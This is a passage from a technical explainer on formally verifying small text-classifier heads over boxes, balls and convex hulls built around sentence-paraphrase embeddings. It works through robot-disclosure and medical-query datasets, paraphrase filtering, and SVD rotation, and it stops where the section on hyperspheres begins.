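# Hyper-rectangles, hyperspheres and convex hulls around paraphrase embeddings as input regions for verifying text classifiers

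## What it means to verify a text classifier over a region

Neural-network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. A text classifier is a network that labels a piece of writing, for example as "medical question" or "something else". To verify a text classifier over a region, researchers convert a sentence and a sample of its rewordings into points in a vector space, draw a geometric shape around the points, and prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere inside the shape.

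Interest in verifying text classifiers comes from applications where missing an input can have serious consequences. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) cites a 2018 California law under which a bot may not mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A chatbot's operator therefore wants a component that recognises the question "Are you a robot?" in any of the countless ways users might phrase it. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) treats this component as a filter in front of the chatbot. Blocking a harmless question only inconveniences the user, but if the filter misses a user asking whether the chatbot is a robot, the operator may have broken the law.

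### The encoder, the head and the query

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The sentence encoder $E$ is a large trained network that maps a sentence to a vector of fixed length $m$, its embedding. Ideally, sentences with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The classifier head $N:\mathbb{R}^m\to\mathbb{R}^n$ is a small network that maps the embedding to $n$ scores, one per class. Training for the task changes only the head. The label of a sentence $s$ is the class with the highest score in $N(E(s))$.

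The verifier, the program that does the proving, receives only $N$ because encoders are too big for it. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) notes that the base version of BERT, a widely used language encoder, has roughly 110 million parameters, while the best verifier of the day could handle a few hundred thousand nodes. Two years later, Casadio and colleagues reported that the same verifier could handle convolutional networks of about ten million parameters, still far fewer than BERT has. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, also leave out the encoder when they verify guardrail classifiers, which filter what goes into or comes out of a language model. One of their classifiers sits on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and they verify only the single layer on top.

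Call the region $S$ and the right label $c$. The query is whether

$$N(x)_c > N(x)_j \quad \text{for every } x \in S \text{ and every } j \neq c .$$

With two classes it helps to define a margin $g(x)$, the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one. The query then asks whether $g$ stays positive over all of $S$. (The guardrail version has one score and a threshold $\tau$, and asks whether the score stays above $\tau$.)

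Verifiers usually test the negation of this statement by searching for a counterexample, a vector in $S$ with $g(x)\le 0$. The terms for the results can therefore be confusing. Kezins and colleagues write "SAT" when a counterexample exists and "UNSAT" when none does, so SAT is the bad outcome. Casadio and colleagues describe a verifier as returning "true" when some input in the region reaches the target output, which is also the bad outcome if the target is the wrong label, but they score a proof as 1 when they count successes.

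### Why the shape of the region matters, and why testing is not enough

Three shapes are natural candidates for $S$. A hyper-rectangle, or box, sets a lower and an upper limit on every coordinate. A hypersphere, or ball, contains every vector within a fixed Euclidean distance of a centre. A convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains the given points, and consists of all their weighted averages. A common kind of box is the epsilon-cube, which is centred on a single embedding and has half-width $\epsilon$ in every coordinate. Many authors call it an "epsilon-ball", because a ball is a cube when distance is measured as the largest coordinate difference.

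The choice of region can determine whether verification succeeds, as a made-up classifier head on two coordinates shows. Let the margin be $g(x)=x_1+x_2-0.5$, and let three rewordings of a sentence have the embeddings $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0.9,0.8)$. The margins are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.2, so the head labels all three correctly. The smallest box around them is the unit square, and the query fails because the margin is $-0.5$ at the corner $(0,0)$. The smallest ball has its centre at $(0.5,0.5)$ and a radius of about 0.71. Its surface passes through $(0,0)$, so the query fails again. The convex hull is the triangle with the three points as its corners. A linear function takes its minimum over a triangle at one of the corners, so the margin never drops below 0.5 and the query holds.

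Testing the three sentences is therefore enough to verify a linear head over the hull, but this rarely works for real heads. For example, a head can compute the margin $g(x)=|x_1-x_2|-0.05$ with two ReLU units (a ReLU returns a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise). The three sentences still pass, with margins of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, but the margin is $-0.05$ at $(0.5,0.5)$, halfway between the first two. That point lies inside the box, the ball and the hull.

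Taking more samples helps only if one of them lands on a misclassified point. A box with 30 coordinates has $2^{30}$ corners, more than a billion, and even checking all of them would guarantee nothing about the interior if the head is nonlinear. Test sentences are also limited because they resemble the training sentences. Gros and colleagues trained a BERT classifier that reached 95.5% accuracy on their test split but 89.5% on 370 new utterances from crowdworkers. Kezins and colleagues point out that attacking a classifier by hand cannot rule out attacks that were not tried.

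The verifier works on the region $S$ as a whole instead of sampling vectors from it. It computes bounds that contain every output the head can give over $S$. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, all of the infinitely many vectors in $S$ get the right label.

### Complete verifiers, incomplete verifiers and the two percentages

Those limits may be exact or conservative. An incomplete verifier replaces the true set of outputs with a simpler, larger set that contains it. If the larger set lies entirely on the correct side, the property is proved. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown". A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or produces a counterexample. For most of their experiments, Casadio and colleagues use ERAN, which is incomplete, and Marabou, which is complete and which, as far as they knew, nobody had applied to text before.

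The standard summary of a verification experiment is the verified fraction (the sources say "verifiability"). Given regions $S_1,\dots,S_\ell$ with right labels $c_1,\dots,c_\ell$,

$$\text{verified fraction}=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} v(N,S_i,c_i),$$

where $v$ is 1 if the verifier proves the label throughout $S_i$ and 0 otherwise. The zero lumps together regions with a real counterexample and regions where the verifier gave up. With an incomplete verifier, or a complete one on a time limit, the verified fraction is therefore a lower bound on the share of regions that the head gets right. It also means that a comparison between two shapes is hard to read unless the same verifier handled both.

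A high verified fraction is easy to get: make the regions tiny. Casadio and colleagues therefore add a second measure, coverage ("generalisability" in their paper). Take a set $T$ of embeddings of perturbed sentences, that is, altered versions of the originals that ought to keep their labels. Then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|T\cap (S_1\cup\dots\cup S_\ell)|}{|T|},$$

the share of those embeddings that fall inside at least one region. The formula mentions neither the head nor the verifier. Its union runs over all the regions, including those on which the proof failed, so a coverage of 40% does not mean that 40% of the perturbed sentences enjoy a guarantee. One huge region can score well here and verify nothing. Only the two percentages together say much about a shape, and even then they do not say how many of the sentences inside regions lie inside *verified* regions.

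### The embedding gap

Coverage is needed because a proof over $S$ is about vectors, and most vectors in $S$ correspond to no sentence. Sentences form a discrete set and the encoder maps each one to a single point, while $S$ is a solid region. Image verification doesn't have this problem, because any vector of pixel values is an image, even if it looks odd. Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch the embedding gap, and it weakens both proofs and counterexamples. A verified region may contain no sentences beyond those used to build it, in which case the proof adds little to testing those sentences. A counterexample may be a vector that no user could produce by typing. Kezins and colleagues cannot supply the prompts for their counterexamples, because each vector compresses a whole prompt and they know of no way to recover the prompt from it.

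The term also covers a different fault, where the encoder places a sentence of the wrong class inside the region. One of the positive sentences in the robot data is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?". The language model Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about what the chatbot is. If that sentence falls in a region verified for the label "asks about identity", the proof guarantees that the head will mislabel it.

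### From images to whole sentences

The method began with epsilon-cubes around images. Each cube contains every image whose pixel values all differ from the original's by at most $\epsilon$. In 2019, Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues applied the idea to text using word substitutions. For each word, the region must contain its vector and those of its permitted replacements, and Huang's group defined theirs as a convex hull. Other researchers used epsilon-balls around word vectors instead. Shi and colleagues verified transformers with up to three layers this way in 2020.

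ANTONIO, a Python library that Casadio and colleagues released in 2023, builds regions around whole sentences instead of single words. They knew of no earlier work on shapes around sentence embeddings. The library generates the perturbations and embeds them in 384 coordinates with the encoder Sentence-BERT. It can then rotate the data and reduce the number of coordinates with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. After that it builds boxes, trains heads, and writes both in the file formats of the annual neural-network verification competition, so any verifier that enters the competition can read them. This helps researchers compare shapes, because earlier methods for text built the choice of region into the verification algorithm, where nobody could vary it separately.

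The authors regard the convex hull as the ideal region but use boxes because a hull takes too much computation in many dimensions. In the 2025 paper, they mention round regions as a possible adaptation but note that boxes take less computation. As a result, most of the measurements on text are of boxes, and the arguments for or against the other two shapes rely more on geometry.

### The two data sets and the baseline head

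These experiments repeatedly use the same two datasets. One of them, R-U-A-Robot, contains 6,800 utterances: 2,720 positives, to which a chatbot should respond by saying that it is a machine, 3,400 negatives, and 680 for which Gros and colleagues found the right response ambiguous. "Are you a nice robot?" is ambiguous because the user may already know that they are talking to a robot and be asking whether it is nice. Many negatives are deliberately similar to positives, such as "Do you know about robotics?". All the positives come from a hand-written grammar, which the team expanded with phrasings from colleagues and crowdworkers.

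Casadio and colleagues merge the ambiguous utterances into the positive class, reasoning that a needless disclosure does less harm than a missing one. That gives 3,400 positive sentences and 3,400 regions. They say their positive set comes from the training data, but 3,400 is the count for the whole data set, and the original training split contains only 2,380 of these sentences, so some of the regions probably surround sentences that were also used to test the head.

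Abercrombie and Rieser (2022) collected the second set for *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI*. It contains 1,417 titles of posts on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions, and 1,500 titles from elsewhere on Reddit. A nurse practitioner graded how serious each query was. For verification, all the grades are merged into a single medical class, and 989 positive training sentences each get their own region. The robot questions all mean nearly the same thing in different words, while the medical titles range from sore knees to "peritonsillar abscess drainage aftercare.. please help", and this difference matters for the geometry.

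In both cases the regions surround only positive sentences. The negative class is everything else, so it has no common meaning for a shape to enclose. Missing a positive is also the more serious error, and a proof over a positive region rules it out for every sentence that falls inside.

The baseline head is a small network with 30 inputs, a hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and 2 outputs, which makes 4,226 parameters including biases. It was trained in the ordinary way, with no attempt to make it easier to verify. Its mean test accuracy over five runs was 93.57% on the robot questions and 94.49% on the medical ones (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024, *NLP Verification*, the preprint of the 2025 study).

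## Sampling paraphrases and turning them into points

To get the points that a region will surround, researchers alter a sentence in several ways, check that its label still fits the altered versions, discard some of them, and convert the rest into vectors. The verifier does not check how the region was made, so it cannot detect a mistake in any of these steps.

### Altering the sentence

Casadio and colleagues alter sentences at three levels. At the character level, they use five rules by Milad Moradi and Matthias Samwald that imitate typing errors: insert a character, delete one, replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard, swap two, or double one. Replacement might turn "Are you a robot?" into "Are you a ronot?". Six more rules delete a word, repeat one, change the word order, negate a verb, switch a verb between singular and plural, or put it in the past tense. Negation turns "Can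 u tell me if you are a chatbot?" into "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?". The label stays the same because the user is still asking what the chatbot is, even though the clause now means the opposite.

Negation is riskier on the medical data because it turns "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee", and it is unclear whether that is still a medical query. Casadio and colleagues say they left out negation and both verb rules for this dataset, partly because many of the titles have no verb. However, they list all six word rules among the medical perturbations used to measure coverage, and a later experiment has exactly six word-level versions of each medical title. Some negated titles may therefore have been included.

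Sentence-level perturbations are full rewordings generated by language models. The first set of experiments perturbs only the medical data this way, using Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on pairs of related sentences. Polyjuice is a counterfactual generator: it produces changed versions of a sentence and lets the user control the kind of change. The second set instead prompts Vicuna-13b, an open-source chatbot, for five rephrasings. For "How long will I be contagious?", Vicuna produced "Will I be contagious for long?" but also "How many years will I be contagious?".

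In the first set of experiments, each region surrounds the original sentence and its perturbations at one level, usually five or six. The second set pools the levels, so a region can surround up to 17 points, made up of the original sentence and 16 perturbations (five character-level, six word-level and five rewordings). Vicuna did not always produce five usable rewordings, and the totals give averages of about 4.2 per robot question and 4.7 per medical title. The robot totals correspond to 2,890 original sentences, although there are 3,400 robot regions.

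### Do the altered sentences keep their label?

Casadio and colleagues had two annotators read 290 pairs of original and altered sentences, 160 from the robot data and 130 from the medical data. For each pair, the annotators judged whether the original label was still correct for the altered sentence.

| Altered sentences | Label still correct (annotator 1 / 2) | Label wrong (1 / 2) | Unsure (1 / 2) |
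|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, character and word rules (110) | 88% / 85% | 1% / 5% | 11% / 10% |
| Robot, Vicuna (50) | 78% / 70% | 20% / 24% | 2% / 6% |
| Medical, character and word rules (80) | 90% / 97.5% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 2.5% |
| Medical, Vicuna (50) | 88% / 74% | 4% / 0% | 8% / 26% |

Vicuna's paraphrases are least reliable for robot questions, because a single word can decide whether a question is about the chatbot's identity. For example, Vicuna reworded a question about whether having emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human" as one about whether feeling would "make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the two sentences as close in meaning but said that the label had changed.

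The two annotators often disagreed about which sentences were bad. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for their labels was 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This figure probably overstates their disagreement. They recorded "yes" as 1, "no" as 2 and "unsure" as 3, and the ICC treats these codes as quantities, so a "yes" against an "unsure" counts as a larger disagreement than a "yes" against a "no". The ICC also tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same. Even so, the two annotators could not produce a reliable list of rewordings to delete.

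These error rates matter more for regions than for single sentences. If 20% to 24% of rewordings no longer belong to the original sentence's class, and the errors are independent, then between 67% and 75% of robot regions with five rewordings contain at least one sentence of the wrong class. The true share is still considerable but probably lower, since bad rewordings are likely to cluster around the same difficult originals.

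Casadio and colleagues report a far smaller problem, with at most 0.09% of the regions in their experiments containing a sentence of the wrong class. But they looked only for negative sentences and altered versions of them. Their count therefore leaves out positive sentences that stopped being positive when Vicuna reworded them, which is the error the annotators found.

### Filtering by cosine similarity

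Nobody can read tens of thousands of altered sentences, so Casadio and colleagues also try an automatic filter. They compare the embedding $v$ of each altered sentence with the embedding $u$ of its original and keep the sentence only if

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}>0.6,$$

which means that the angle between the two vectors is below about 53 degrees.

With Sentence-BERT as the encoder, the filter keeps 99% of the word-level versions of positive robot questions, 88% of the character-level versions and 67% of Vicuna's rewordings. So it discards about one in eight sentences with a harmless typo but keeps nearly all the negated sentences. With two larger GPT-based encoders, it keeps 79% and 82% of the same Vicuna rewordings.

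The 67% is close to the share of rewordings that the annotators accepted, but the filter and the annotators may not reject the same sentences. Casadio and colleagues judge the filter by how verification results change. In their best setup, the verified fraction rises from 15.9% to 21.9% on the robot data and from 70.6% to 73.5% on the medical data. They also retrained the head on the filtered regions, so the rise may not come only from better points. The number of robot regions containing an altered negative sentence also rose, from one to three.

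The filter also seems to favour rewordings that reuse the original's words. Casadio and colleagues measure this with ROUGE, a score for the overlap between two texts. Their unfiltered scores seem to be in the wrong columns, because the overlap in word pairs is higher than the overlap in single words, which is almost impossible. If so, the share of a rewording's words that also occur in the original rises from 0.50 to 0.57 after filtering in the robot dataset. The filter would then be removing some of the more inventive phrasings, which are the most useful to have in a region because they are the hardest to anticipate.

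The filter reliably limits how far a sentence can be from its original, so it is better at removing distant sentences than mislabelled ones. If embeddings have length 1, as they do with this version of Sentence-BERT, then $\|u-v\|^2=2-2\cos(u,v)$, and every sentence that passes the filter lies within 0.89 of its original.

*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer way of generating paraphrases to find rewordings that confuse models which mark an object in an image from a written description. It relies on a text autoencoder, a pair of networks, one that turns a sentence into a vector and one that turns a vector back into a sentence. The method samples vectors near the original sentence's vector, decodes them, and uses reinforcement learning to move towards the most damaging paraphrases, with a penalty for straying too far. Such a decoder would be useful for verification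 because researchers could pick points in a region and read them as sentences, but the classifier head would then have to take the autoencoder's vectors as its input.

Paraphrases from better generators still need checking. Zinkovich and colleagues labelled 310 pairs by hand and asked two large language models which paraphrases were valid. Depending on the model and the prompt, only 48% to 63% of the paraphrases that the models accepted were valid. Adding a cosine filter and a rule against changes in capitalisation or final punctuation raised this to 60% to 80%. Their cosine threshold of 0.825 cannot be compared with 0.6 because they used a different encoder. The test was also hard, because the paraphrases came from attacks and a missing capital letter was enough to make one invalid, which would not matter for a robot question.

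### From 384 coordinates to 30

The version of Sentence-BERT in these experiments has 22 million parameters. To get from its 384 coordinates to the head's 30, Casadio and colleagues first rotate the data and then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which computes

$$z=W^{\top}(x-\mu),$$

where $x$ is an embedding, $\mu$ is the mean of the data, and the columns of $W$ are the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most. Keeping 30 columns speeds up training and verification and makes the verifier's bounds less loose. PCA finds the same directions in the data whether or not someone has rotated them first, so with this order the final axes are those of PCA.

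The reduction can bring two points closer together but never move them apart. If a robot question and a harmless question differ mainly along the 354 discarded directions, their reduced embeddings are almost identical, and any region around one is likely to contain the other.

The choice of encoder also affects the size of the regions, although the size figures can be misleading. Casadio and colleagues repeated the experiments with S-GPT, a family of GPT-based encoders, in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The S-GPT regions had volumes 52 to 55 orders of magnitude larger than the Sentence-BERT ones. The researchers link this to the lower verified fractions for S-GPT, in line with their finding that larger regions are harder to verify.

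Volumes from different encoders are not comparable, because each encoder has its own scale. Volume in 30 dimensions is a product of 30 lengths, so a factor of $10^{52}$ to $10^{55}$ corresponds to regions only about 54 to 68 times wider per coordinate (assuming 30 coordinates for every encoder). This difference can arise because one encoder produces longer vectors. Multiplying every embedding by 60 and dividing the head's first-layer weights by 60 leaves the classifier's scores unchanged and every region exactly as hard to verify, but it increases each region's volume by a factor of $60^{30}$, or about $10^{53}$. A fairer comparison would divide each region's volume by the volume of a box around the whole data set under the same encoder.

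### What one stray sentence does to each shape

Some regions cannot be verified whatever their shape, because the head misclassifies at least one of the points used to build them, and the box, the ball and the hull all contain that point. With Sentence-BERT, the baseline head recognises 91% of the positive robot questions in the test set but only 72% of them after perturbation.

A rewording that no longer fits its original label is equally harmful for all three shapes. If the head correctly classifies it as negative, no proof is possible. Otherwise, there is an embedding gap, and any proof guarantees that the head misclassifies it.

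The shapes differ when a paraphrase keeps its label but its embedding is far from the others. For the medical title "Hair loss!", Vicuna generated "Thy scalp doth reveal a lack of locks!", which is still about hair loss, but its embedding may be far from those of plainer paraphrases.

A made-up example shows how adding one stray point changes each shape's volume. Before the addition, there are 60 points in 30 dimensions, two on each axis, at $0.1$ and $-0.1$. Real regions have fewer points, but a convex hull needs at least 31 to have any volume in 30 dimensions.

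| Shape | Stray point at 0.3 on one coordinate and 0 on the rest | Stray point at 0.3 on every coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest box | 2 times larger | about $10^9$ times larger |
| Smallest ball | about $10^9$ times larger | about $4\times10^{27}$ times larger |
| Convex hull | 2 times larger | about 7 times larger |

The box stretches in every coordinate where the stray point lies outside the range of the other points. Each affected side doubles in width from 0.2 to 0.4, so stretching 30 sides multiplies the volume by $2^{30}$, or about a billion.

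The ball has the same radius in every direction, so a point that is unusual in one direction widens it in all 30. In the first case, its centre moves to 0.1 on the affected axis and its radius doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. If the centre has to stay where it was, the radius must triple to reach the stray point.

The hull gains only a spike, made up of the lines from the stray point to the old hull. The hull's volume grows roughly in proportion to how far the stray point sticks out. The spike can still make a proof fail if the head misclassifies any point in it, but the hull excludes the large regions that the box and the ball add elsewhere.

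Deleting the stray point shrinks all three shapes, but it also excludes a paraphrase that keeps the original sentence's label. The region becomes easier to verify partly because it covers less of what users might type.

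## Building a hyper-rectangle around the points

A hyper-rectangle is the easiest of the three shapes to build because it treats each coordinate separately. Suppose a sentence and its perturbations have $q$ embeddings, and let $x^{(i)}_j$ be coordinate $j$ of the $i$-th one. The box around them is

$$H=\{x\in\mathbb{R}^m : a_j\le x_j\le b_j \text{ for every } j\},\qquad a_j=\min_i x^{(i)}_j,\quad b_j=\max_i x^{(i)}_j .$$

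Any smaller box with sides parallel to the axes would leave out at least one of the points.

Casadio and colleagues give the time complexity of building a box as $O(m)$, proportional to the number of coordinates. Finding the limits also requires reading all $q$ points, so $O(qm)$ is more accurate. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and its six word-level versions, a program reads $7\times 30=210$ numbers and keeps 60 limits. To test whether a new embedding lies in the box, the program compares it with those limits and stops at the first failure. Casadio and colleagues measure coverage on 144,500 perturbed robot questions. Checking all of them against 3,400 boxes requires at most 30 billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in a few minutes.

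### The epsilon-cube as a special case

In this notation, the epsilon-cube around an embedding $\hat{x}$ has $a_j=\hat{x}_j-\epsilon$ and $b_j=\hat{x}_j+\epsilon$. The cube doesn't depend on any paraphrases, so it extends equally far along every axis, however much rewording moves the embedding along it. A box around paraphrases can have the same volume but a very different shape. For example, a 30-dimensional cube with sides of 0.1 has a volume of $10^{-30}$, and so does a box with 15 sides of 0.2 and 15 of 0.05.

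The original sentence is always at the centre of its epsilon-cube, but it can be at the edge of a paraphrase box if rewording tends to move the embedding in one direction. For example, if the original is at $(0,0)$ in the plane and three perturbations are at $(1,1)$, $(4,3)$ and $(3,4)$, the box around all four points runs from 0 to 4 in both coordinates, so it has area 16 and the original is at a corner. A cube centred on the original needs $\epsilon=4$ to reach all three perturbations, which gives it an area of 64.

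In practice, researchers choose a much smaller $\epsilon$ because verification fails on large cubes. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, worked with robot questions in all 384 coordinates and could verify cubes only up to $\epsilon=0.001$. They report that the closest points in the data are about 0.05 apart. The corners of the largest verified cube are $0.001\sqrt{384}\approx 0.02$ from its centre, so none of the verified cubes could have contained a second sentence from the data set.

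### Why a box is loose

A box contains every combination of values within its limits, including combinations that never occur. In the four-point example, the two coordinates rise together, but the box limits each one separately to between 0 and 4. It therefore also contains the corners $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, which are three units from the nearest embedding. If the head mislabels $(4,0)$, the proof fails, even if the head correctly labels every point near the four embeddings.

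The wasted space grows with the number of dimensions. If points are spread along the line from $(0,\dots,0)$ to $(1,\dots,1)$ in 30 dimensions, the box around them is the whole unit cube. Only two of the cube's roughly one billion corners lie on the line. A corner with 15 ones and 15 zeros is 2.7 away from the line, which is only 5.5 long.

A box can also be too small. Suppose seven paraphrases define a box and an eighth comes from the same source. In any one coordinate, the eighth has a $2/8$ chance of being the smallest or largest of the eight, so it stays within the box's limits with probability $3/4$. If the 30 coordinates were independent, it would stay within all of them with probability $0.75^{30}$, or about 1 in 5,600. Real coordinates are correlated, which usually raises this probability. Even so, a region needs some room around its points to contain unsampled paraphrases, and that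 room should be where new paraphrases are likely to fall.

### Rotating the data by singular value decomposition

The four points lie close to the diagonal, so a box with sides along and across the diagonal should fit them better. Casadio and colleagues find such directions by singular value decomposition (SVD). Put the embeddings in the rows of a $q\times m$ matrix $X$ and factorise it as

$$X=U S V^{*}.$$

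The columns of $U$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, as are the columns of $V$. $S$ has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $V^{*}$ is the transpose of $V$ when all entries are real. The first column of $V$ is the unit vector $v$ that maximizes $\|Xv\|^2$, the sum of the squared projections of the points onto $v$. Each later column maximizes the same sum among unit vectors perpendicular to the earlier columns.

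The rotation $A$ should turn these directions into the coordinate axes, so $V^{*}A=I$. Since $V^{*}V=I$, the solution is $A=V$, and the rotated data are $XV$. A "rotated box" is the ordinary minimum-and-maximum box around the rows of $XV$.

For the four points,

$$X^{*}X=\begin{pmatrix}26&25\\25&26\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $V$ are the eigenvectors of $X^{*}X$, with eigenvalues 51 and 1. Multiplying $X$ by $V$ gives the new coordinates:

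| Original point | Position along the diagonal | Position across the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,1)$ | 1.41 | 0 |
| $(4,3)$ | 4.95 | 0.71 |
| $(3,4)$ | 4.95 | −0.71 |

The widths are $7/\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$, so the area falls from 16 to 7. (This $V$ also reflects the plane. Changing the sign of its second column removes the reflection and leaves the widths unchanged.) In the original coordinates, the rotated box has corners at $(4,3)$, $(3,4)$, $(-0.5,0.5)$ and $(0.5,-0.5)$. The last two lie outside the old box, so a proof over the box of area 16 does not cover all of the box of area 7.

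The SVD rotation minimises the volume of the box for these four points, but not in general, contrary to what Kezins and colleagues say. SVD depends on sums of squares, while a box depends only on the extreme values. For example, the four corners of a unit square and a fifth point at $(0.9,0.9)$ have an axis-aligned box of area 1. The fifth point lies inside this box, so it doesn't affect the area, but it makes the sum of squares largest along the diagonal. SVD therefore rotates the data by 45 degrees, and the rotated box has area 2.

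SVD can also give poor directions if the points are far from the origin, because it then tends to find the direction from the origin to the points instead of the direction in which they spread out. Moving the four example points ten units to the right does not change their arrangement, but it increases the area of the rotated box from 7 to 15.2. The documentation of pytom-3d, a Python library for three-dimensional surface data, recommends first moving the points so that their mean is at the origin. Casadio and colleagues apply SVD to $X$ itself and do not mention this step. Leaving it out probably does less harm with hundreds of coordinates, since it mainly affects one axis.

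### Why the rotation adds no error

Rotating the data would be useless if it changed the classifier's answers. It doesn't, as long as the head's first layer undoes the rotation. Suppose this layer computes $Mx+b$, where $M$ is its weight matrix. A rotated embedding is $x'=V^{*}x$, so $x=Vx'$ and

$$Mx+b=(MV)x'+b .$$

A head with first-layer weights $MV$ therefore gives each rotated embedding the same scores that the old head gave the original embedding. For example, a unit with weights $(2,1)$ outputs 11 for the point $(4,3)$. After rotation, the weights are $(3/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt2)$ and the point is $(7/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt2)$, so the output is still $10.5+0.5=11$. Apart from rounding, verifying the new head over the rotated box is the same problem as verifying the old head over the slanted region.

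Putting the rotation in the first layer is useful because it makes the verifier's input region an ordinary box. In the original coordinates, a rotated box is a zonotope, which is a centre plus a set of line segments added together. Casadio and colleagues note that every verifier supports boxes but most of the leading ones do not support zonotopes.

Kezins and colleagues apply this identity to their single-layer heads. Training the head on rotated embeddings from the start would avoid the need to correct its weights.

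### One rotation for the data set or one for each sentence

The 2025 study does not specify whether it computes $V$ once from the whole data set or separately for each sentence, and the two choices give very different boxes.

A rotation computed separately for each sentence gives a box with no volume when there are fewer embeddings than dimensions. With seven embeddings, the $7\times 30$ matrix $X$ has at most seven non-zero singular values, so at least 23 columns of $XV$ contain only zeros, and the box has zero width in those coordinates. (If the mean is subtracted first, at least 24 widths are zero.) Even with 17 embeddings, at least 13 widths are zero. A proof over such a box is valid, but a new paraphrase falls inside only if it matches the box exactly in all of those coordinates, which almost never happens.

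The published volumes rule out a separate rotation for each sentence, which would have made every volume zero. Casadio and colleagues report an average of about $10^{-30}$ for their word-level boxes around robot questions, which corresponds to a width of roughly 0.1 per coordinate. The paper on ANTONIO also lists rotation as a step in preparing the data set, before any boxes exist (Casadio and colleagues). The competition benchmark *safeNLP*, which uses ANTONIO to prepare its data, supplies one network for each data set along with thousands of queries, whereas per-sentence rotation would require a different first layer for every query. The evidence therefore points to a single rotation for the whole data set.

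When all boxes share a rotation, a rotated embedding can be tested against any box with 60 comparisons, whereas separate rotations would require multiplying by a new $30\times30$ matrix for each box. The shared decomposition is also computed only once, which takes about a billion multiplications for 6,800 sentences in 384 coordinates.

The disadvantage is that the shared axes follow the main directions of the whole data set, which may not be the directions in which the paraphrases of one sentence vary. If the four example points belonged to one sentence and the rest of the data spread out horizontally, the shared rotation would barely turn the axes, and the rectangle's area would stay close to 16.

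The clearest measurement of rotation on real sentences comes from the 2022 paper, for a single box around all 1,904 positive training questions in 384 coordinates. Rotation reduced the share of negative test questions inside the box from 7.25% to 0.78%, or from 37 sentences to 4 if the test set is 15% of the data. It also reduced the share of positive test questions inside, from 74.26% to 54.90%. With rotation, Casadio and colleagues needed to split the positives into only 4 clusters, instead of 29, to exclude every negative test question.

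Rotation was therefore much better at excluding negatives than at keeping positives. But the gain may be much smaller for single sentences, because a box around one sentence matches the axes of the data far less well than a box around a whole class does. The 2025 study has no unrotated boxes for comparison, so it cannot show whether this is true.

If the data is rotated before principal component analysis reduces it to 30 coordinates, the rotation has no effect on the final axes. *safeNLP* lists the rotation after the reduction. Principal components are already uncorrelated, so applying SVD to the same centred data returns the same axes. The later rotation therefore changes the boxes only if $V$ comes from different points, such as the positive sentences alone. This may be what happens, since Casadio and colleagues say they want to align the boxes with the sentences of the desired class.

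Kezins and colleagues rotate each cluster of harmful prompts separately, which works only if the clusters are large. One of their settings for the Llama classifier allows clusters of as few as 25 prompts. A cluster of 25 spans at most 25 of the model's 4,096 dimensions, so its hyper-rectangle would have zero width in at least 4,071 directions.

### Faults to check before verifying

A width can be zero even without a per-sentence rotation. Casadio and colleagues leave out changes of letter case because such changes do not alter the embedding. A box around "Are you a robot?" and "are you a robot?" would therefore be a single point, and verifying it would be no better than testing one sentence. The simplest fix is to move every limit outwards slightly. This also protects against rounding errors. Every limit comes from one of the points, so with seven points and 60 limits, the average point lies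 on more than eight faces of the box, and embedding the same sentence again can give a slightly different point that falls outside.

Many SVD routines can also return a shortened $V$ that leaves out the directions with no spread. For seven points in 30 dimensions, this is a $30\times7$ matrix. It still satisfies $V^{*}V=I$, but the first-layer identity also needs $VV^{*}=I$, which holds only for a square $V$. The identity still holds for the seven points, but for a new paraphrase the shortened matrix discards any part of its embedding outside their seven directions. The paraphrase can therefore appear to be inside the box when it is not, and the head may give it a score that the proof does not cover.

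Programmers can also easily forget to apply the rotation when the classifier is in use. The rotated box in the four-point example has limits of 0 and 4.95 along the diagonal and −0.71 and 0.71 across it. If a program compares unrotated embeddings with these limits, it rejects $(1,1)$, $(4,3)$ and $(3,4)$, three of the four points that define the box. It also accepts $(4,0)$, which is in the empty corner that the rotation was supposed to remove. The deployed system therefore needs the same mean, reduction matrix and rotation as the verifier's data. It should store $V$ instead of computing it again, since SVD does not determine the signs of the columns and a second run may flip some of them.

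A correctly built box can still contain sentences of the other class. Suppose a negative sentence has its embedding at $(3.5,0.5)$. It lies inside the box of area 16, so the proof must fail if the head labels this sentence correctly. After rotation its coordinates are $(2.83,2.12)$, which lie well outside the box of area 7. Rotation will not always remove such sentences, and the verifier cannot detect them. Testing whether a point lies in a box takes very little computation, so researchers can check every known negative sentence against every box before verification, then shrink or split the boxes that contain one.

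## Building a hypersphere around the points

A hypersphere, or ball, has one centre $c$ and one radius $r$:

$$B=\{x\in\mathbb{R}^m : \|x-c\|_2\le r\},\qquad \|x-c\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (x_j-c_j)^2}.$$

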